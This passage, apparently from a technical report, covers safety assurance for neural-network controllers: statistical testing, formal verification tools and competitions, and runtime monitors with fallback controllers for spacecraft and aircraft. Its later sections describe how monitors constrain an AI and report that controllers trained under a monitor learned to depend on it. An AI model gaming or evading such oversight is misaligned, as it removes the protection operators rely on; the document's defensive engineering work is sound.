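The 3/T rule does not use what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference does, by starting with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the test results. However, few engineers can justify a probability for every possible rate, and an arbitrary choice can make the answer too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that engineers can defend, then uses the prior that agrees with those statements and gives the most pessimistic result.

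Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 0.0005 of demands. In the worst case, the system fails at exactly that rate if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that 50 failure-free demands reduce this worst-case probability to 0.00057, because testing would have exposed a system that failed on most demands. Further testing cannot bring it below 0.0005, because the expert made no claim about lower rates.

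Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Let ε be the failure rate the engineers aimed for, θ their confidence before testing that they achieved it, p the higher rate they want to claim, and c the confidence they want in that claim. With no failures, the required amount of operation is approximately:

T = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Suppose engineers want 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails no more than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and they designed it to a goal of 10⁻⁷. The simple rule requires 300,000 failure-free hours. If the engineers can justify 90 per cent prior confidence that the controller meets the design goal, they need about 75,000 hours, which 100 units can accumulate in about a month. If they can justify only 10 per cent, they need about 520,000 hours.

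This helps with moderate targets but not enough with extreme ones. With 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ would still take 86,000 years of testing on one unit. With 95 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires no testing, so the claim rests entirely on what the engineers believed beforehand. Such beliefs can be badly wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

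A more achievable aim is to predict safety over a limited period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start with the probability that a system has no dangerous design faults. If that is 92 per cent, an accident-free record supports 95 per cent confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be accident-free. A growing fleet accumulates operating time faster, so if operators add units at a constant rate, one accident-free year supports confidence in roughly the next year and a half. Operators could use such calculations to decide how quickly to expand a fleet.

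Prior confidence helps least with learned components, because its strongest grounds are a simple design and a proof that the design is correct, which these components generally lack. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing much of the prior on simple conventional safety systems around the learned component, so the confidence comes mainly from those systems rather than the neural network.

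### Which hours count as evidence

All these calculations assume that the test resembles future use. Suppose a controller fails once in every 100 hours of extreme heat and never otherwise, and extreme heat makes up 1 per cent of the year. Its average failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the SIL 1 limit. Yet 100 units could run from October to January, accumulate nearly 300,000 hours without meeting extreme heat, and pass. Running more units at once shortens the test without exposing them to other seasons. Similarly, more simulator runs would not have exposed the navigation fault in NASA's DART spacecraft, because the simulator modelled the speed reading as perfect.

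Someone must also notice and correctly record each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when they try to interpret the data cautiously, if their records count a classifier's errors without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms.

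Successive test results may also be related. For example, ten almost identical temperature readings in one second do not give a controller ten independent tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports from earlier work that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusion of a reliability assessment.

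Whether a fleet provides independent trials depends on what triggers its failures. For example, 100 solar inverters, which convert the direct current from panels into the grid's alternating current, might all run the same learned controller. Shared conditions can reduce the evidence they provide, but their shared design does not, because the test is meant to measure how often that design fails. If a fault depends on local conditions, such as shade on one roof, 100 inverters provide close to 100 times as much evidence as one. If it depends on a grid disturbance that reaches them all, the amount of evidence depends on the number of disturbances. After 12 disturbances without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure in the next one is still about 22 per cent, however many inverters took part.

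Charged particles usually strike satellites separately, so operators can reasonably add up satellite-hours to estimate how often random bit flips cause failures. A solar storm or a faulty navigation signal can affect many satellites together, so each such event should count as far fewer trials than the number of satellites affected. Satellites in different orbits also provide more varied evidence than the same number in a single orbit.

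Retraining can also invalidate the operating hours already accumulated. If 100 units receive a retrained model every month, each version accumulates only about 73,000 hours, enough to bound its failure rate at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The fleet could run for decades without any version accumulating enough hours to show that it meets the SIL 1 limit.

Engineers can carry over some evidence from an earlier version if they have good reason to believe that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support their target claim. If engineers were 99 per cent confident that an update had not made the car less safe, the new version needed 19 million more miles. If they were 80 per cent confident, it needed 170 million, more than the original had needed. This was because prior confidence in the original design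 was stronger than the confidence that the update was no worse.

### Opposing conclusions about AI and safety functions

One conclusion is that a learned component cannot carry a high-integrity safety function. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Without that understanding, assessors can only test the component from the outside, which gives very little confidence. Nuclear regulators likewise hold that nobody can yet quantify an AI component's probability of failure.

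The case against using AI is strongest for functions that run continuously, where SIL 3 requires 30 million failure-free hours. It is weaker for functions that act on demand, where SIL 3 requires about 3,000 failure-free demands. A plant may have only a few real emergencies in its lifetime, so engineers would have to simulate nearly all the demands. The case then depends mainly on how far they can trust the simulator, rather than on the number of tests required.

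Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, agree that testing alone cannot assure the safety of a capable neural network, but conclude that it often does not have to. They argue that operators usually want AI to improve performance and can leave safety to conventional equipment. In one of the two designs they describe for adding AI to an existing plant, the plant already has an independent safety function, and engineers add a learned controller beside the old one. A monitor tracks the plant and selects which controller to use in each control cycle. Engineers must show that the additions cannot interfere with the safety function, but they do not have to show that the AI is safe. The AI can even keep learning during operation.

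The other plant has no independent safety function, so the monitor and the old controller must keep it safe. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will switch to the old controller in time, that the old controller can recover from the state the plant is in at that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this can work for many plants, depending on how quickly conditions can become dangerous.

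Their argument is convincing where a simple, independent safety function exists, but the AI's behaviour still affects the risk. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller triggers it once a year, the plant is left unprotected in an emergency about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller triggers it 20 times a year, this happens about once in 50 years. The AI may also create emergencies that develop faster than the shutdown system's designers expected. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make a related point about self-driving cars. They argue that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it protects.

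Testing is much better suited to the remaining requirement. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a learned controller triggers the shutdown system no more than once a year, engineers need a total of three years of operation without a trigger, which three similar plants could provide in one year. The tests would still have to cover the relevant conditions, and engineers would have to start again after a major retraining.

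The approach is harder to apply where safety depends on interpreting a complicated scene. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could keep to its lane without AI by following a cable buried in the road. A plant owner can often do something similar by adding a pressure gauge, but a spacecraft landing on unfamiliar ground can't rely on equipment installed there beforehand.

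## What can be proved about a neural-network controller

A test shows how a controller behaved on the inputs it received. For a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave on every input in a region, including untested ones. Such a proof needs no operating hours, and it can supply some of the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini found necessary for testing to support extreme reliability targets. But the proof concerns a mathematical function, and engineers still have to show how that function relates to the real plant or spacecraft.

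### Stating and proving a property

Formal verification of a network starts with an input region and a set of forbidden outputs. For a pressure vessel, the region might contain every combination of pressure above 11 bar and temperature between 20 and 80 degrees, and the forbidden outputs might be all commands that open the feed valve further. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general problem. Given a network Φ, an input region X and a forbidden set S, a program called a verifier must show that:

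Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X

The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in the region that produces a forbidden output), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when the number entering its ReLU is positive. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes a valve command:

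u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The requirement is that u never exceeds 3.

Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and u is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The first neuron outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they can never both output 2 at once. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

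Splitting on which neurons are active removes the problem, because u is then a simple linear formula in each case.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for u | Largest possible u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input, so u is at most 2 and the requirement holds. The bound is exact, since x₁ = 1 gives u = 2.

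Two neurons give four cases, but 300 neurons could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many neurons stay active or stay inactive over the whole input region, so they need no split. Even so, verification is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every network.

Modern tools therefore try a cheaper calculation before they split. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Putting that line in place of each ReLU gives:

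u ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel because both lines keep x₂ as a variable, and the resulting bound is just tight enough to prove the requirement without splitting. If the limit were 2.5, a tool would have to split, for example on the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where that sum is zero or negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the line bounds the second by 2, so this case needs no further splitting. Where the sum is positive, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both cases, which makes three final cases instead of four. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and on large networks it can avoid most of the cases.

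### From Reluplex to current tools

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network took five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft and scored five possible advisories.

Reluplex searches for an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. If there is none, the property holds. Apart from the ReLUs, all the conditions on such an input are linear, and the simplex algorithm is a long-established way to solve linear conditions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex extends this algorithm by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output values to break the ReLU's rule, then repairing the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases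 only when the repairs fail. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that splitting on every ReLU makes the search grow exponentially. By delaying the splits, Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools each completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the network satisfied the property in 139 checks and found an input that violated it in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

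Those results come from an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between tasks.

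| Task | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Checks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Power flow on a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image recognition, conventional networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
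| Image recognition, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 checks allowed only one pixel to change, so they covered a very small input region. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use attention, the mechanism behind large language models, which multiplies varying quantities together and is harder to enclose between straight lines. The researchers who supplied the transformer checks had also removed the easy ones, so 123 of 200 is not the success rate on typical inputs.

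Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that labelled 57 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 per cent of all the test images that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 3 per cent of its range.

Verifiers themselves have bugs. The organisers awarded 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, were penalised at least once. Some penalties were for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs, which are harder to catch. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but almost none of those checks has a known counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would have got the same score. The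 runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

### Worst cases on a power grid

Grid operators solve a problem called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without violating limits on voltages, lines and generators. For alternating current, the equations are nonlinear and slow to solve. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the answer thousands of times faster, but its answer may violate a limit.

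Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, described how to find the largest violation such a network could cause for any demand in a given range. They represented every ReLU as a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact size of the worst violation and the demand that causes it. Large networks have too many of these variables for the method to be practical.

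Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used α,β-CROWN instead, on test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. One of their two designs predicts the voltage at every bus, and standard formulas then give the line currents and generator outputs. The checks covered any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of the nominal value at each bus. Since α,β-CROWN can only check whether violations stay below a chosen value, the researchers searched for the lowest value it could prove, halving the range of possible values at each step. They tried a lower value after a proof and a higher one after a counterexample or a timeout. The worst violation cannot exceed the lowest value proved but may be far below it.

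Each network was trained once normally and once with a penalty based on its worst-case bounds. The results for the 793-bus grid are below, with voltages as multiples of the normal voltage.

| Voltage-predicting network, 793 buses | Normal training | Training with worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proved ceiling on voltage violations | 53.0 | 0.35 |
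| Match to active-power demand at individual buses | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Training time | 19.9 hours | 28.3 hours |

The violation of 53 times the normal voltage shows that the bounds had become too loose to be useful; it is not a realistic forecast. The drop to 0.35 gives engineers a stronger guarantee, but part of the drop probably comes from the second network being easier to analyse, since the worst violation in the test cases went up. The second network also matched local demand less well.

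Operators usually keep grid voltage within 5 or 10 per cent of normal, so a possible violation of 35 per cent of normal voltage is still far too large. Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure may have to fall further before widespread use. They eliminated line-flow violations on the 57-bus grid but not on the larger ones. Excessive generator settings are less of a concern, because ordinary software can cut them back to the limit.

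These results look much weaker than the 68 out of 69 power-flow checks that α,β-CROWN settled in the competition. Those checks covered small changes around individual demand patterns, while Giraud and colleagues tried to cover the whole range of demand at once, which is the wider guarantee that a controller in continuous use needs.

### Following the controller and the physics together

Even if every command stays within its limits, a series of permitted commands can still overfill a tank. Closed-loop verification therefore follows the controller and the equipment together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the system one time step at a time:

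next state = state + (natural motion + effect of command + disturbance) × time step

The verifier starts with a set containing every possible initial state. It bounds the commands that the network could give in any of those states and computes a set containing every state the system could reach one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the steps computed. The verifier can also prove that the system reaches its goal by showing that one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal.

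The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow. Suppose a room's temperature is within 1 degree of its target, and at each step the controller removes half the error. After ten steps the true error is at most 0.001 degrees. A crude verifier bounds the error between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two ranges as if the correction did not depend on the error. The computed range of the error grows to ±1.5 degrees after one step and about ±58 after ten, even though the controller works perfectly.

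Rotation causes another kind of growth. If a tool stores each set as an upright box, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. Re-boxing after each of eight such turns makes the box 16 times as wide, although the original square is back where it started. Tools can reduce both effects by keeping formulas that link later states to the initial one, by using more flexible shapes than boxes, or by splitting the sets into smaller pieces. All of these take more computation.

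Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 standard problems, two of which involved spacecraft. In one, a network controls the orientation of a rigid body described by six variables. Three tools proved the required property over 30 steps, in 2.4, 3.5 and 20 seconds. In the other, one spacecraft docks with another in two dimensions. This problem has only four variables, but over 40 steps none of the four tools that could handle it reached a conclusion, which leaves open whether the controller is safe.

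In the version of the docking property described by *POLAR-Express* (2023), the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 120 control steps. The limit depends on its distance from the target and is roughly 0.27 metres per second. The spacecraft starts 24 to 26 metres from the target along each axis, at about 0.19 metres per second. To prove the property, the computed set of possible speeds must stay below the limit at every step, which leaves little room for overestimation to accumulate.

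*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) avoids following the sets over many steps. It uses a certificate, a function that assigns a number V to every state. Suppose V starts at 10 or less, can never be negative, and falls by at least 0.1 at every step until the spacecraft docks. The spacecraft must then dock within 100 steps. If V is above 10 in every unsafe state, the spacecraft can never enter one on the way. The verifier has to check only what happens in a single step, though it must do so for every relevant state. (Control barrier functions, which some runtime monitors use to correct commands, rest on a similar idea.)

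The researchers trained a network to supply V and used a verifier to look for states that broke the conditions. They added any such states to the training data and repeated the process until the verifier found none. They chose the smallest networks for which this would finish in a reasonable time. Before attempting proofs, they ran 4,000 simulated trials of each controller design. Small networks learned to dock reliably, but even large ones did not learn to do so safely every time.

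*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the research programme behind this work, describes the work as state of the art but also as exposing the limits of current methods. These methods suit controllers with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple physics, which includes many control loops in industrial plants but not a lander that steers by camera.

### What a proof leaves open

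**The property may be the wrong one.** Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes whether a verifier is sound for the property it is given from whether that property captures what people need. The ACAS Xu checks concern which advisory a network gives in certain situations. Proving all of them would not show that two aircraft never collide, because that also depends on how both pilots and aircraft respond. For image networks, the usual property is that small changes to a picture do not change its label. A network that consistently mistakes a boulder for flat ground can satisfy this property. Writing the right requirement may be harder than proving that a network meets it, as Bloomfield and Rushby's study of aircraft accidents would suggest.

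The physical model may also be inaccurate. Akinwande and colleagues calculated the state only at separate moments, so their proofs do not cover what happens in between. In the competition's drone task, the physical model was a small neural network that researchers had trained to imitate a drone, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to a real drone. Engineers can add a disturbance term to cover modelling errors, but they have to know how large those errors can be. Giraud and colleagues' formulas for line currents depend on the layout of the grid, so their proof no longer applies when a line fails and the layout changes. Ohio's grid lost three major lines in 37 minutes during the 2003 blackout, so a useful guarantee would have to cover many combinations of failed lines.

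A proof can account for sensor errors that have a known limit. If each reading in the two-neuron example could be wrong by up to 0.1, the input region widens to between −1.1 and 1.1, and the largest command rises from 2 to 2.2, still below the limit of 3. But no such margin covers a gauge frozen at yesterday's value, because the network then responds correctly to a state that no longer exists. Cameras are harder to handle because nobody can write a formula for every possible image of a runway. For an aircraft-taxiing task in the competition, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers. The proofs cover only images this network can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet runway at dusk.

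**The deployed arithmetic may differ from the verified arithmetic.** Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. Ladner and colleagues had to check counterexamples in one fixed software version because borderline results could change between versions. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with a wide margin, such as a maximum command of 2 against a limit of 3, but it might invalidate a proof that the command stays below 2.999999. Compressing a network to fit a spacecraft's small processor produces a new network, which needs its own verification.

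Some tools can bound the effect of small changes to a network's parameters, but a bit flip caused by radiation can change a parameter by far more than such a bound covers. On a spacecraft, the proof therefore also depends on error-correcting memory.

Retraining a controller invalidates both earlier proofs about it and the evidence from its operating hours, but a verifier can repeat the ACAS Xu checks in an afternoon. If operators retrain a small controller every month, proof may be the only strong evidence they can produce again each time.

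### Large general-purpose models

Large language models are far beyond what these methods can cover. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of attention in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and current models are thousands of times larger. In each layer, the paper examined 480 combinations of text sample, attention unit and word position, drawn from only five samples. The results bound how the model distributes its attention when its internal values change slightly, but not what it writes.

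Faster computers alone would not close the gap. A pressure reading varies smoothly, so one calculation can cover a whole range of readings, but text has no comparable ranges. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of only ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Proofs become feasible only if the permitted inputs follow a compact set of rules, as they would if an operator could send just a few fixed forms of command. The paper also considers limiting how sharply a model's output can respond to its input, but argues that this would remove the sharp distinctions the model needs.

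The forbidden outputs are just as difficult to define. "Never give an operator dangerous advice" does not translate into an inequality the way "never open the valve above 12 bar" does. One competition task comes closer to verifying language systems by checking small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a larger system. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 checks and found counterexamples to 662. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and receive 30 numbers that a language model has computed from the text, but the proofs do not cover the language model.

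Engineers who connect a general-purpose agent to a plant can still prove something useful if they restrict what the agent can send. Suppose the agent can only propose a pressure set point, and a short program rejects any value above 11 bar. If the agent has no other route to the equipment and cannot change the program, the engineers can prove that no set point above 11 bar reaches the controller, whatever the agent writes.

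## Monitors and fallback controllers that limit the AI

A fixed limit works for commands that are always dangerous, such as a set point above 11 bar, but the danger of most commands depends on the situation. A one-second thruster burn is harmless 10 kilometres from a space station but could cause a collision at 10 metres. For such commands, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a monitor predicts the result of each command and a fallback controller takes over if the system would otherwise become unsafe. Engineers do not have to prove anything about the AI, so it can be a neural network of any size.

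### How runtime assurance works

The same steps repeat in every control cycle:

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which that command would leave the system.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the system within its safety limits from then on.
4. If it could, the AI's command goes to the equipment unchanged. If not, the fallback controller's command goes instead.

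The third step is necessary because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to save it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system within its limits.

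Sometimes engineers can derive a formula for the safe set, which the monitor can evaluate almost instantly. For more complicated systems, the monitor simulates the fallback controller's actions from the predicted state. The simulation can cover only a limited time, so it must end in a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise.

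This design goes back to the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) looked for ways to change industrial software without making it less dependable. Sha published his best-known account of Simplex in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

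The same principle applies to ordinary software. A program can use a fast but unproven sorting routine if it checks the result and falls back on a slow, proven routine when the check fails. A physical command is harder to check because nobody can take it back once the equipment has acted, so the monitor has to predict what the command will do.

### Ground-collision avoidance and ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance has already saved lives in aircraft flown by people rather than AI. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered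 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The standards body ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example in its practice standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The later edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still intended mainly for them but allows some uses on crewed aircraft and in ground systems. It describes surrounding the complex function, such as a machine-learning autopilot, with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function, which serves as the fallback controller.

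These four components must be as dependable as the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the complex function can be less dependable. It could even be a commercial product whose source code the aircraft's developer has never seen. Developers can also update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which would help with components that are retrained often. According to the standard, this architecture will not suit every use. European space standards, published by ECSS, include a similar concept called a "safety cage".

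### A docking example

Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a target in a straight line and can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared. The fallback controller simply applies full braking. From a distance d, the highest speed at which the craft can still stop in time is:

maximum safe speed = √(2 × 0.05 × d)

At 100 metres the maximum safe speed is √10, or about 3.16 metres per second, so the craft is safe at its current 3.10. The AI now proposes one second of thrust towards the target, as strong as the brakes. The craft would then be moving at 3.15 metres per second and be 96.9 metres from the target, where the maximum safe speed is 3.11. It would need 99.2 metres to stop, so it would hit the target at about 0.5 metres per second. The monitor must reject the command, even though the collision would be about a minute away.

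The monitor could let the craft coast for one second, because 3.10 metres per second is still just below the limit at 96.9 metres. It could not allow another second of coasting, because the limit at 93.8 metres is 3.06 metres per second.

These results depend on accurate measurements and on thrusters that brake as hard as expected. If the craft is really 95 metres away when its sensor reads 100, the limit is 3.08 metres per second and the craft is already too fast. If the thrusters deliver 10 per cent less braking than expected, the limit at 100 metres falls to 3.00 metres per second. Engineers therefore set the monitor's limit below the theoretical maximum by enough to cover the largest errors they expect.

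### Adjusting a command with a control barrier function

A monitor that can only accept or reject commands may intervene abruptly. Another kind of monitor, called a filter here, changes the AI's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. The usual tool is a control barrier function, h, which is positive or zero in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents it as a way of enforcing safety with minimal interference. In every safe state, at least one available command u must satisfy:

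rate of change of h(x) under u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary of the safe set. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks as the system approaches the boundary and reaches zero there. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the resulting guarantee that some controller can always keep a system that starts in the safe set inside it. In each cycle, the filter finds the command closest to the AI's that satisfies the condition.

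In the docking example, h can be the difference between the maximum safe speed and the actual speed v. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used a function of this form to prevent collisions. If engineers choose α(h) = 0.5h, the condition limits the acceleration towards the target to:

u ≤ 0.5h − 0.05 × v / √(2 × 0.05 × d)

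At 100 metres and 3.10 metres per second, h is 0.062 and the limit is 0.031 − 0.049 = −0.018. The filter replaces the AI's acceleration of 0.05 with braking of 0.018, about a third of the thrusters' maximum. If the craft were moving at the maximum safe speed, h would be zero and the condition would require full braking of 0.05. The thrusters can always supply the braking the condition requires, so h is a valid control barrier function.

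### Experiments with simulated and emulated spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of intervention in simulation. A 12-kilogram spacecraft started 9.85 kilometres from its target under a conventional controller that did not account for the safety limits. The speed limit fell as the craft approached, to 0.61 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.2 at the target. The craft broke the limits without a monitor but stayed within them under each of the four designs below.

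| Judging whether a command is safe | Intervention | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the safe set | Switches to a fallback command | 1.00 |
| Formula for the safe set | Adjusts the AI's command | 3.25 |
| Simulation of the fallback controller | Switches to a fallback command | 11.31 |
| Simulation of the fallback controller | Adjusts the AI's command | 13.33 |

The third design switched rapidly between the two controllers, which could wear out the thrusters on a real craft. The safety comparison used only one starting position, so it shows that the designs can work but not how often they would fail.

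In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) used learned controllers for a harder task, in which a small craft had to fly around another and inspect its surface while obeying limits on distance, speed, pointing, temperature and power. They trained ten neural networks with a filter based on control barrier functions and ten without, and tested each on the same 100 cases. The networks issued a command every ten seconds, but the filter ran every second because it could have missed dangers at the slower rate.

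| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps in which the craft broke any limit | 4.736% | 0.215% |
| Time steps in which it was too close to the other craft | 0.144% | 0% |
| Typical fuel use, as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Typical time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Both groups completed the inspection, but the filtered one used 46 per cent more fuel. Most breaches without the filter were of the distance-dependent speed limit. The training score did not include this limit, and a score that did might have prevented some of them. The remaining breaches with the filter occurred when no command could satisfy every limit. The researchers had designed the filter to relax the other limits before the one that prevented collisions.

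Laboratory tests by Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues showed that the filter can fail to prevent a collision when measurements are imperfect. Small drones in a cage imitated the motion of spacecraft on a reduced scale, while a conventional controller was set to steer towards a collision. When the filter received simulated positions, it stopped the simulated craft at 10 metres, the distance at which the two craft would touch. When it received the drone's measured position, the craft crossed that boundary before settling near it, so a real craft would have hit its target. The researchers suggest using filters that allow for disturbances.

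Training an AI with a monitor can also make the AI itself less safe. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers under various arrangements and tested them with the monitor on and off. In one two-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with a monitor learned to rely on it to correct them, and succeeded in 92 per cent of tests with it on but only 34 per cent with it off.

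Penalising a controller during training each time the monitor intervened made it less likely to depend on the monitor. In the three-dimensional version of the task, controllers trained this way succeeded in 89 per cent of tests with the monitor and 92 per cent without it. In the two-dimensional version, their success rate still fell from 73 per cent with the monitor to 46 per cent without it. Engineers should therefore test a learned controller in simulation with the monitor off before assuming that the two provide separate layers of protection.

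### How much risk remains

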